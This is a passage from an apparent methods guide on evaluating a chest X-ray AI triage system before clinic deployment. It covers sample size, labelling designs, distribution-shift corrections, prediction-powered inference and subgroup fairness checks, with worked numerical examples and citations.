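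When a condition is rare, it is tempting to collect known cases from one source and healthy people from another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review, explains why this inflates results: the cases tend to be the sickest patients and the controls the healthiest, so the doubtful patients in between are missing. It cites an analysis of 184 studies in which this design overstated performance about threefold. (The measure was an odds ratio; sensitivity itself cannot triple.)

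The remedy is to pick both groups from one complete list of patients suspected of having the disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tried this on patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The estimates, averaged over 100 simulated draws, were close to those from the full group, though smaller samples of controls gave more variable results.

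Cases and controls also need to come from the same years and machines. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on deliberately unbalanced sets of Swedish breast X-rays, then applied those thresholds to representative data. When the cancers came from later years and the healthy women from earlier ones, the systems' false positive rates were 87% to 130% higher than with a properly set threshold, mainly because scanner models and software had changed in between. Thresholds set on images from GE scanners raised the false positive rate on Philips images by 63% to 442%. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images.

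### Rejected images and the test period

Software can reject an image as too dark or badly cropped, and researchers often remove such images before testing. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* assessed a commercial product only on X-rays of adequate quality. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of emergency patients, excluded doubtful diagnoses from its sensitivity calculation. Basar and colleagues excluded 68 patients whose X-ray or CT was incomplete or technically inadequate. These exclusions make the test easier than clinical use, because clinics still have to deal with patients whose images are blurred.

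Rejected images should therefore stay in the sample, and the evaluator should score them by what would happen in use. Suppose 186 clinic patients have the condition and the software rejects the images of ten. If it flags 151 of the other 176, its sensitivity on accepted images is 86%. But a rejected image raises no alert, so the ten are also missed cases, and sensitivity in use is 151/186, or 81%. If the clinics instead treat every rejected image as urgent, the ten count as correct alerts, and healthy patients with rejected images count as false alerts. If some diagnoses are doubtful, the evaluator can report the results both ways, first counting all the doubtful cases as disease and then counting them all as healthy.

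Test cases should also date from after the training period, because the system will work on images newer than those it learned from. A random split across years hides the effect of new scanners, software and treatments. For example, a British model that predicts which COVID-19 inpatients will deteriorate did well on 8,239 patients in London, but Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that it needs another validation because vaccines have since been introduced. Using later cases also keeps training images out of the test, although the clinics should still check whether any of their patients appear in the hospital's archive.

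### Setting the reference standard

The people who label the test cases should not see the system's output. A radiologist who knows that the system raised an alert may look harder at a faint shadow and call it disease, which would make the system seem more accurate than it is. Basar and colleagues kept their radiologists blind to the output until the labels were final.

At least two people should label the cases independently, so that the evaluator can measure how often they disagree. Raw agreement is misleading when a condition is rare. Two radiologists who each call 2% of images positive would agree on about 96% by chance alone (0.02² + 0.98²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

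kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two radiologists agree on 97% of images, kappa is only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A third radiologist can then settle the disputed cases. The readers in Basar and colleagues' study chose labels by consensus, so the study could not measure how reproducible those labels were.

At low prevalence, a few wrong labels can greatly distort measured sensitivity. Suppose a sample has 186 patients with the condition and 9,114 without it, and the labellers wrongly mark 1% of the healthy patients as ill. That adds 91 false cases to the 186 real ones. A system with a true sensitivity and specificity of 86% flags about 160 of the real cases but only 13 of the false ones, so its measured sensitivity is 173/277, or 62%. Double-checking every positive label prevents most of this error and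 takes little work, because there are few positives.

When a disease may become evident only later, measured accuracy depends on the length of follow-up. Schurz and colleagues scored radiologists' original readings against cancers diagnosed within different periods after the mammogram. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% at 12 months, 73% at 24, 54% at 36 and 33% at 48, because the longer periods included cancers that were harder to see at the time of the mammogram, or perhaps not yet there. A short period favours the radiologists over an AI system, because doctors soon diagnose the cancers that the radiologists flagged, while those they missed come to light later. Schurz and colleagues judged three years to be the shortest period that avoids this bias.

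The definition of disease should match the one users will apply. Basar and colleagues used CT to confirm each finding, but counted it only if a radiologist could also reasonably identify it on the X-ray. By that standard, the product's sensitivity ranged from 64% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) to 91% for fractures. The standard is fair to the software, since no reader could report a tiny nodule that the X-ray does not show. But a clinic that wants to know what share of its patients with lung disease will get an alert must also count the cases the X-ray does not show, which will lower the share.

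### How many cases the test needs

For sensitivity, only patients with the condition count. The number needed for a chosen margin of error is

positive cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 86% to within 5 percentage points, the clinics need 1.96² × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.05², or 186 positive cases after rounding up. At 2% prevalence, finding 186 takes about 9,300 consecutive patients. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give this formula and similar ones for specificity and predictive values. They suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide, which is the margin used here.

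The same 9,300 patients would be enough to estimate specificity to within 0.7 percentage points and the positive predictive value of 11% to within 1.6 points. The required sample size therefore depends on how precisely the study must estimate sensitivity.

The calculation depends on guesses about sensitivity and prevalence, which the study itself will measure. If sensitivity is really 80%, the same margin takes 246 positive cases, or 12,300 patients. If prevalence is 1.5%, finding 186 cases takes 12,400 patients. Even with correct guesses, 9,300 patients will yield fewer than 186 cases about half the time, and a 90% chance of reaching 186 takes about 10,200. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, account for both uncertain guesses and chance variation in the sample, so that researchers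 can set the probability of reaching their target precision. Some patients will also lack a usable label. If the clinics expect to lose 5% this way, they should start with about 9,800 to end up with 9,300.

A sample large enough to estimate sensitivity precisely may still be too small to show reliably that the system meets the required minimum. With 186 positive cases and a true sensitivity of 86%, the system would have about a 97% chance of passing the clinics' 75% minimum. If the minimum were 80%, it would pass only slightly more than half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would then require about 320 positive cases, or 16,000 patients.

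Older advice was to collect at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues argue that such rules ignore the particular model and setting. They recommend calculating the sample size separately for four measures and using the largest:

- the ratio of observed cases to the number the model predicted;
- the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme;
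- the AUC;
- net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alerts from the gain from correct ones.

For the COVID-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, estimating the ratio required 423 patients, the slope 949, the AUC 347 and net benefit up to 407. The study therefore needed 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. With the 233 patients implied by the 100-case rule, the observed risk at a given predicted risk could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to the next, compared with 5 to 15 points with 949. Riley and colleagues provide free software, *pmvalsampsize*, for these calculations. Users supply the inputs, which usually come from the original development study or a pilot.

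Measuring calibration can require far more patients when the outcome is rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of predictions for ovarian cancer surgery, applied Riley and colleagues' method to an outcome with 2% prevalence. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected cases to within 0.1 required 18,839 patients, about twice what the X-ray system needs for sensitivity. Whittle and colleagues say that calculations for a threshold should supplement, never replace, those for calibration. That advice matters most where a doctor reads the score as a probability or the clinics plan to change the threshold. If staff see only an alert, as in the example, the clinics could reasonably prioritize sensitivity and the share of correct alerts. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also found, for the COVID-19 model, that deciding whether the model was worth using required considerably fewer patients than measuring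 its calibration precisely.

When the number of patients is fixed, the evaluator can calculate the margin of error from that number. A clinic with records for only 3,000 patients would expect 60 positive cases and a margin of nearly 9 percentage points. It could pool its data with similar clinics, or accept the wider margin and report it.

### Labelling fewer cases

The system can score 9,300 stored images overnight, but radiologists need weeks to label them and spend most of that time on healthy patients. The clinics can avoid much of this work by labelling the images of all patients who are likely to have the condition and only a random share of the others, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

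Suppose the system raises 1,436 alerts among the 9,300 patients, and 160 are correct. Another 1,000 patients have no alert, but the report from their original visit mentions a lung abnormality, and 22 of them have the condition. The remaining 6,864 patients include only four cases. The radiologists label everyone in the first two groups and a random one in five of the rest. Each labelled patient from that last group counts five times, to represent themselves and four unlabelled patients. Estimated sensitivity is the weighted number of cases with an alert divided by the weighted number of all cases.

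| Patients the radiologists label | Number labelled | Positive cases expected | Margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,300 | 9,300 | 186 | ±5.0 points |
| A simple random sample | 3,809 | 76 | ±7.8 points |
| All alerts, all abnormal reports, one in five of the rest | 3,809 | 183 | ±6.2 points |

The weighted design needs 59% fewer labels than labelling everyone, but the margin widens from 5.0 to 6.2 points because a few heavily weighted patients can move the result. If the one-in-five sample contains no cases, estimated sensitivity is 160/182, or 88%. If it contains two, they count as ten, and the estimate is 160/192, or 83%. To get the margin back to 5 points, the clinics could run the system on about 14,200 patients and label about 5,800 of them, still far fewer than the 9,300 labels needed when everyone is labelled.

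The saving depends on how well the old reports identify the missed cases. Without those reports, the clinics could label all the alerts and a quarter of the other patients. This would take about 3,400 labels and give a margin of 9.5 points, wider than that of a simple random sample of the same size. Under any design, the radiologists should receive the images in shuffled order so that they can't tell which had alerts.

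### When the test finds no failures

A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each case fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% confidence limit for p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If software processes 300 images without crashing, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 images without a crash.

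The rule also applies to the one-in-five sample above. If none of the 1,373 labelled patients has the condition, up to 0.22% of the 6,864 patients they were drawn from could still have it. That would be 15 patients, enough to lower the system's sensitivity from 88% to 81%.

### Testing a vendor's closed system

A buyer can do all of this without the model's code or training data, using only a runnable copy of the software and the buyer's own cases and labels. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this at a community health system in Mississauga, Ontario, that was considering a vendor's chest X-ray triage model. The model marks each image as normal or abnormal so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first.

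The team ran the model on the 250 most recent eligible X-rays and compared its output with labels taken from the original reports, which a radiologist had verified. The vendor had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. The team measured a sensitivity of 75.2% (95% confidence interval 66.8% to 82.4%) and a specificity of 82.9%. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because the model detects ten kinds of abnormality and a radiologist's report can mention others.

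The team also assembled 160 difficult cases, including poor-quality images, rare findings and urgent cases. The model's sensitivity was only 50% to 52.5% on critical, unusual and solitary findings. It missed an obvious case of air trapped in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. Hand-picked cases like these reveal dangerous failures that may not show up in 250 ordinary images, but evaluators should report the results separately because nobody knows how to weight them to match the clinic's own mix of cases.

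Sanayei and colleagues estimate that the full set of 410 images is about 1% of the site's annual X-rays, and that staff could collect over 80% of it in six months. A set this small was enough because about half of the site's X-rays showed some abnormality. Their method requires 68 positive cases to check a reported sensitivity of 95% against a minimum of 85%. At 50% prevalence, 136 images would supply those cases, but the clinics, where prevalence is 2%, would need 3,400 patients.

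Before the test, the buyer should get the exact version number and threshold in writing, along with a promise that neither will change during the test. It should also ask which hospitals and years supplied the training data. If the vendor refuses to say, the buyer can limit the test to images taken after the vendor released that version, which cannot have been in its training data. The buyer should also request the raw score for each image. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs, so they could not calculate an AUC, check calibration or try another threshold.

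If the clinics use the results to choose a new threshold, they need to test it on fresh cases, because they have used this sample for tuning.

### Keeping the sample secret

A developer who has seen the test cases can tune the system to them, deliberately or not. The safest arrangement is for the buyer to run the software on its own computers with no outside connection, so that neither images nor labels leave the building. If a product runs only on the vendor's servers, the buyer can mix the test images into its routine traffic, keep the labels to itself, and contractually forbid the vendor from storing the images or training on them.

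The buyer should give the vendor overall results rather than a list of errors, and limit how many versions the vendor may submit, because repeated scoring is a form of tuning.

This conflicts with another good use of the results. Sanayei and colleagues want hospitals to share failures with developers so that models improve. The buyer can do both by holding back part of the sample. Once the buyer sends a case to the developer, that case should be treated as development data and replaced before the buyer tests the next version.

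Someone other than the developer should run the test. NIST recommends independent assessors, or at least internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Small buyers can share the work. Swedish hospitals, regional cancer centres and research groups do this through VAI.B, the platform used in Schurz and colleagues' study, to test AI systems on breast X-rays from three regions. In the X-ray example, the teaching hospital is the developer, so its radiologists should not label the clinics' images, and its engineers should have no access to the clinics' archive during the test.

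## Estimating performance when few deployment cases have labels

Some evaluators can label only a few deployment cases, or none. In the X-ray example, they would still have the hospital's labelled images and the clinics' archive of unlabelled ones. They can use both sets to forecast how the system will perform at the clinics, but they must make an assumption about how the hospital and the clinics differ. If that assumption is wrong, the forecast can be further from the truth than the system's original score on the hospital's images.

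### Weighting old cases to match the new setting

Importance weighting counts an old case more heavily if its type is more common in deployment. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in the development data, q(x) its frequency in the deployment setting, and ℓ(x) the average loss on cases with that input. If ℓ(x) is the same in both settings, the expected loss in deployment is

R(Q) = Σ q(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [ q(x) / p(x) ] × ℓ(x)

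where Σ adds up all possible inputs. The right-hand side is an average over the development data in which each case has the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). With n labelled old cases, whose losses are L₁ to Lₙ, the estimate is therefore

estimated R(Q) = (1/n) × [ w(x₁) × L₁ + … + w(xₙ) × Lₙ ]

This works under two conditions. The relationship between inputs and correct answers must be unchanged, so that ℓ(x) stays the same. Every kind of case met in deployment must also occur in the old data, because where p(x) is zero, there is no old case to weight.

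Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labelled test images, 900 from fixed scanners and 100 from portable ones. The system is right on 95% of the fixed-scanner images and 80% of the portable-scanner images. At the clinics, 40% of images come from fixed scanners and 60% from portable ones.

| Scanner | Old cases | Correct | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 900 | 855 | 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.444 | 400 | 380 |
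| Portable | 100 | 80 | 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 | 600 | 480 |
| Total | 1,000 | 935 | | 1,000 | 860 |

Estimated accuracy moves from 93.5% to 86%. The margin of error (for a 95% confidence interval) grows as well. Before weighting it is 1.96 × √(0.935 × 0.065 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. After weighting, each scanner type contributes its own sampling error, multiplied by its share at the clinics:

1.96 × √( 0.4² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 900 + 0.6² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 ) = 4.7 points

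Almost all of this comes from the second term, because 100 portable images now determine 60% of the result. A common summary of the loss is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would carry the same information:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.444² + 100 × 6²) ≈ 265

The figure of 265 is slightly too high because the formula treats all cases as equally variable, when the system errs most on the heavily weighted portable images. A random sample of about 206 clinic patients would give the same 4.7-point margin. If the hospital can label more of its archive, it should choose portable images. Another 200 would cut the margin to 2.8 points, while another 900 fixed-scanner images would leave it at 4.7.

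If only 10 of the 1,000 images were portable, each of those 10 would have a weight of 60, the effective sample size would be 28, and the margin would be 15 points. Statisticians sometimes reduce large weights by raising all the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) traces this method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) combines the results from several powers. These methods help to fit a model, where added stability can justify a little bias, but they can mislead in a validation. With a power of one half, the estimate for the X-ray system would be 90.7%, plus or minus 2.5 points, and this narrower interval excludes the true 86%.

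Real cases differ in many traits at once, so the evaluator has to estimate the weights. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) notes that estimating p(x) and q(x) separately works poorly with many traits. A common alternative is to train a second classifier to tell deployment cases from old ones. With equal numbers of each, an old case that this classifier rates 75% likely to come from the clinics gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. This approach fails on raw X-rays. Zech and colleagues' network could almost always identify an image's hospital, and a classifier that accurate would give nearly every old image a weight close to zero.

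It is better to weight on a few recorded traits that differ between the settings and affect how often the system errs. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, build on this idea of "prediction error modifiers". They note that importance weighting is inefficient even with the right weights, and propose a doubly robust estimate. They fit a model that predicts the loss from a case's traits, average its predictions over the unlabelled deployment cases, and then use the weighted old cases to correct the model's average error. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the weights or the loss model is right.

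Neither method helps if the recorded inputs no longer mean what they did before. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. When they simulated customers becoming less active, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. They then simulated a database fault that recorded half the customers as having no activity. Weighting was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 for assuming no change. It had given more influence to old customers who really were inactive, and who often leave, but many of the new customers recorded as inactive were as active as ever.

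### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Weighting by scanner type would also lead the clinics to overestimate the share of their alerts that are correct. The weighted sample still has the hospital's 20% prevalence, so the estimate is 61%, when the true figure is 11%. The accuracy estimate was free of this error only because, within each scanner type, the system is right equally often on ill and healthy patients.

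Under label shift, the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) depends on the correct answer. When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, each ill patient in the old data counts as 0.02/0.20, or 0.1, and each healthy one as 0.98/0.80, or 1.225. The 1,000 hospital images produced 187 correct alerts and 52 false ones. Multiplying the scanner and prevalence weights changes these counts to 17.2 and 137.2, so 11% of alerts are correct. But the sensitivity estimate now depends mostly on the 20 ill patients with portable images, and its margin of error is nearly 11 percentage points.

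If the clinics don't know their prevalence, they can estimate it from how often the system raises an alert. Some alerts come from ill patients and some from healthy ones, in proportions that the hospital has already measured. Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. On fixed scanners the system has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If it raises alerts on 6.8% of the clinics' fixed-scanner images, prevalence is 1.8/90, or 2%.

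When a condition is rare, small errors in the inputs can make this estimate badly wrong. If the false-alarm rate at the clinics is really 6%, the same alert rate implies a prevalence of 0.9%. At 4% it implies 3.1%, and at 7% the formula gives a negative prevalence. The estimate also assumes pure label shift, but clinic patients may well have earlier-stage disease or different minor ailments.

Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that uses the full scores instead of the alerts. It starts with an initial estimate of prevalence, adjusts every score to fit that estimate, averages the adjusted scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. It requires scores that were well calibrated in the old setting. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a variant that starts from the cases on which the classifier is most confident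 and assumes that these make up most of the sample. If a new scanner causes confident mistakes, the starting point will be wrong.

A new setting may also need a new threshold, even if the AUC stays the same. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If new scanner software halved every X-ray score, the AUC would not change, but many alerts would disappear. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested ways of setting thresholds for a detector of AI alignment failures. Saerens and colleagues' correction did not help, but fitting the threshold to ten labelled items from each benchmark recovered most of the lost performance. Ten labels would help the clinics little, because at 2% prevalence a random sample of ten patients would include no ill patients 82% of the time.

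### Estimates from unlabelled data alone

The same unlabelled data can support different forecasts. At the hospital, 23% of fixed-scanner images raised an alert, and 83% of those alerts were correct. At the clinics, only 6.8% of fixed-scanner images raise an alert. The clinics may see fewer suspicious images, with a suspicious image meaning disease as often as before. That is covariate shift in the system's output, and 83% of alerts would still be correct. Alternatively, fewer patients may be ill, which is label shift, and only 28% of alerts would be correct. Both explanations fit the observed alert rate. If radiologists checked 30 alerts, they would expect to confirm about 25 under the first explanation and 8 under the second.

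Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this problem is general. Even if we knew the old distribution and the distribution of new inputs perfectly, we could not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions strong enough to determine how the correct answers there depend on the inputs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, offer one workable assumption, that only the labels and a few features change in frequency. The X-ray example meets this assumption because only prevalence and scanner type change.

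Other methods use the model's confidence, such as the average thresholded confidence method proposed by Garg and colleagues. The evaluator uses labelled old data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. For the X-ray system, 93.5% of hospital images would lie above the threshold. The share of clinic images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on those images. In tests on image and language datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method fails when a shift makes the model wrong more often without making it less confident, which can happen when the model relies on a shortcut.

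Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate this way, but it is the least useful one for a rare condition. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate the model's confidence separately for each class and combine several confidence measures. They tested the method under 197 shifts. Most were artificial distortions of everyday photographs, and seven were real changes in which institution the images of skin lesions came from. On average, their estimates were off by 3 percentage points for accuracy, 8 for AUC, 16 for sensitivity and 24 for positive predictive value. These errors were smaller than those of existing methods, but an error of 24 points would make a forecast of the clinics' 11% useless.

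Li and colleagues designed the method for changes in scanner, protocol or site. They warn users to check that the labels mean the same thing in both places and that the patients are similar. They consider its estimates of positive predictive value reasonably reliable only if prevalence is similar and the condition is not extremely rare, and the clinics meet neither requirement. In such cases, Li and colleagues advise confirming the estimates with a modest labelled sample.

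A changed mix of cases can also lead to choosing the wrong model. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared ways to pick the best model for classifying blood cells without labels from the new setting. A rule based on how evenly a model spread its predictions across cell types picked the best model when every type was equally common, but failed consistently when the mix was skewed.

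### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A small number of human labels from the new setting removes much of the guesswork. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them to correct a much larger number of cheap machine labels. Suppose a language model reads the original radiology reports for 9,300 clinic images and decides which patients had the condition. Judged by these labels, the triage system is right on 90% of images. Radiologists then label a random 400 images. On 20 of them the machine label had wrongly counted the triage system as right, and on 4 it had wrongly counted it as wrong. The machine labels therefore overstate accuracy by 16/400, or 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 86%. In general,

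estimate = average machine result over all N cases + average of (human result − machine result) over the n cases that have both

The margin is 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the 400 human labels alone. Radiologists would have to label about 790 images to match it without the machine labels. The margin is smaller because the human labels are used to estimate the average human–machine difference, and these differences vary less than the results themselves. When n is much smaller than N, the sampling variance is roughly the variance of the differences divided by n.

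The correction removes bias however poor the machine labels are, but poor labels can widen the margin of error. A tuned version therefore multiplies the machine results by a factor λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores them, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI evaluation, explains that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and that a well-chosen λ gives a variance no larger than that of human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs. When the machine labels carry no information, these formulas reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas.

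Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the tuned version matches another of theirs. Evaluators can therefore use survey methods, for instance to decide how many labels to collect in each stratum. Mozer also shows that applying one average correction to every group can distort comparisons between them. Suppose the machine labels put accuracy at 96% on fixed scanners and 86% on portable ones, but the true figures are 95% and 80%. The machine labels overstate accuracy by 1 point on fixed scanners and 6 points on portable ones, which averages to 4 points at the clinics. Subtracting 4 from both estimates gives 92% and 82%, so the gap between scanners appears to be 10 points instead of 15. More human labels won't fix this unless the evaluator calculates a separate correction for each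 scanner type.

The human-labeled cases also have to be a random sample of the deployment cases, or be selected with probabilities the evaluator knows. Choosing which cases to label next based on early results breaks the usual assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the method for evaluators who use earlier human preferences to choose which language models to compare next.

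*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to measures that, unlike accuracy, are not simple averages, including sensitivity, false-alarm rates and AUC. It also provides versions for when the human-labelled cases have a different mix of inputs from the unlabelled ones. Because the condition is rare, a random sample of 400 of the clinics' images would include only about eight patients who have it. That is too few to correct an estimate of sensitivity well, so radiologists would still need to label a larger share of the alerts and abnormal reports than of the rest.

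### Labels that exist only for some people

Old data can also have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined which cases have a known outcome. A bank learns whether people repay a loan only if it approved them, and a hospital learns a blood-test result only if a doctor ordered the test. If the teaching hospital had used CT scans to decide which patients were ill, it would have answers mainly for patients whose doctors had been worried about them. A score based on those patients would be weak evidence of how well the system performs on everyone else.

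In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston handle selective labels and covariate shift together. Let D be 1 if an old case has a label and 0 if not, and let π(x) be the chance that a case with traits x has one. The expected loss in deployment is then

R(Q) = E[ w(x) × D / π(x) × L ]

averaged over all the old cases. The weight w(x) adjusts for the new mix of patients, and 1/π(x) lets each labelled patient stand in for similar patients without a label. Portable images have a weight of 6 in the X-ray example. If only half of the hospital's portable patients had a CT scan, each of those who did would count 12 times.

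The formula relies on four assumptions:

- among patients with the same recorded traits, having a label is unrelated to the outcome;
- the link from traits to outcome is the same in both settings;
- every kind of patient had some chance of getting a label;
- no kind of patient is vastly more common in deployment than in the old data.

The combined weights can be very large, so Ulichney and Coston also model the loss and use the weighted cases to correct the model's errors, much as Morrison and colleagues do.

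They tested the estimate on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first experiment they used patients' real traits but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error, and they hid about 70% of the source hospital's labels. The more labelling depended on age, the more a method that corrected only for covariate shift overstated the error. A method that corrected only for selective labels was roughly unbiased at the source hospital but biased at the other three. The combined estimate had the least bias at all three. At two of them, however, its total error, which also counts random variation, was no lower than that of one of the simpler methods, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

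This experiment favoured the method because the simulated labelling depended only on recorded traits. A second experiment used real results from four laboratory tests, such as markers of heart damage. Patients had a result only if a clinician had ordered the test. For one marker of cardiac stress, the combined estimate of the model's error was clearly higher than the uncorrected estimate at two of the hospitals. The difference shows that the choice of method matters, but not which estimate was closest to the true error, because the outcomes of the untested patients are unknown.

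When Ulichney and Coston simulated data that violated the first or second assumption, every method became biased, including their own. Neither assumption can be tested directly with the available data. The first is especially doubtful in medicine, where a doctor may order a test because the patient looks ill, which the record may not show.

### External patients matched to the development population

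Evaluators can also weight in the opposite direction, making outside patients resemble those in the development data. They might do this after a finished system performs poorly in an external validation, which is a test at another site. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue that such a result reflects both the quality of the model and the difference between the patients. If performance recovers after weighting, the difference between the patients explains the drop. If it does not, the model may have overfitted its training data, or the relationship between patients' traits and outcomes may differ at the new site.

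They demonstrated this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They left out each hospital in turn, built a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days, and tested it on the one left out. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). At four of the five hospitals, the external score differed from the internal one. After matching, the gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained at Hospital 5.

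Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the relationship between patients' traits and mortality may differ at Hospital 5. Mortality there was 2.7% before matching and 2.8% after, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. Matching uses only patients' recorded traits, so it cannot remove a difference in how often similar patients die. Chance could also explain the lower mortality, since the hospital had about 45 deaths among 1,672 patients and would have had about 57 at a rate of 3.4%. The Brier score also complicates the comparison because it depends on mortality itself. Predicting the average risk for every patient would score about 0.029 where 3% die and 0.038 where 4% die.

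A good matched result supports using the model on patients like those it was built for, but poor performance at the new site still matters. If the X-ray evaluator weighted the clinics' images to match the hospital's scanner mix, accuracy would rise from 86% to 93.5%. That would confirm that the software works as it did at the hospital, but the clinics' radiologist would still open about nine urgent images for each true case. Matching can also fail when the outside data contain few patients of a kind common in the development data, because weighting cannot make up for missing patients.

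For a hospital that plans to adopt the model, Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore leave the hospital's mix of patients unchanged and split the results by how closely each patient resembles the development data. They measure resemblance with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress a patient's record and then rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so a large error marks an unusual patient. The developers can share the trained network without sharing the patient records it was trained on.

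The mortality model performed much worse on the unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. At Hospitals 2 and 3, where few patients were unfamiliar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues would allow the model's use if software withheld its predictions for those patients. At the other three hospitals, where a substantial share of patients were unfamiliar, they recommend adapting the model to these patients.

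## Checking fairness among the people the system will meet

Even when a sample matches the clinics' patients perfectly, results averaged over everyone can hide a group for whom the system works badly. To check fairness, an evaluator measures errors separately for different groups, such as men and women or members of different ethnic groups, to see whether the system makes many more errors for any of them. The developer may already have done this on the development data, but those results may not hold in the clinics, because the patients, images and labels can all change between settings, and can change more for one group than for another.

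### How equal error rates become unequal

Suppose one ethnic minority makes up 10% of the clinics' patients, and most of its members live near clinics that have only portable scanners. On each type of scanner, the X-ray system has the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone (95% on fixed scanners, 80% on portable ones), and its operating threshold stays the same.

| Patients | Portable images at the hospital | Sensitivity and specificity at the hospital | Portable images at the clinics | Sensitivity and specificity at the clinics |
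|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 10% | 93.5% | 96% | 80.6% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 93.5% | 56% | 86.6% |
| All patients | 10% | 93.5% | 60% | 86.0% |

The hospital correctly found no difference between the groups, but at the clinics the system misses 19.4% of ill minority patients and 13.4% of other ill patients. Comparing the groups within each scanner type would show no gap, which suggests that the equipment is the cause and that better scanners would help more than retraining the model. The evaluator should also report each group's overall miss rate, because minority patients still face the higher risk.

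Prevalence can differ by group too. With sensitivity and specificity both at 86%, 11% of alerts are correct in a group where 2% of patients have the condition, but only 6% in a group where 1% do. When prevalence differs, an imperfect system cannot have equal sensitivity, equal specificity and an equal share of correct alerts across groups, so someone has to decide which measure matters most.

Poor labels can hide a gap between groups or reverse it. Of every 100 ill minority patients at the clinics, the system flags about 81 and misses 19. If ten of those 19 never return to a doctor and the evaluator counts them as healthy, measured sensitivity for the group is 81/90, or 90%, and the system seems to work better for these patients than for everyone else.

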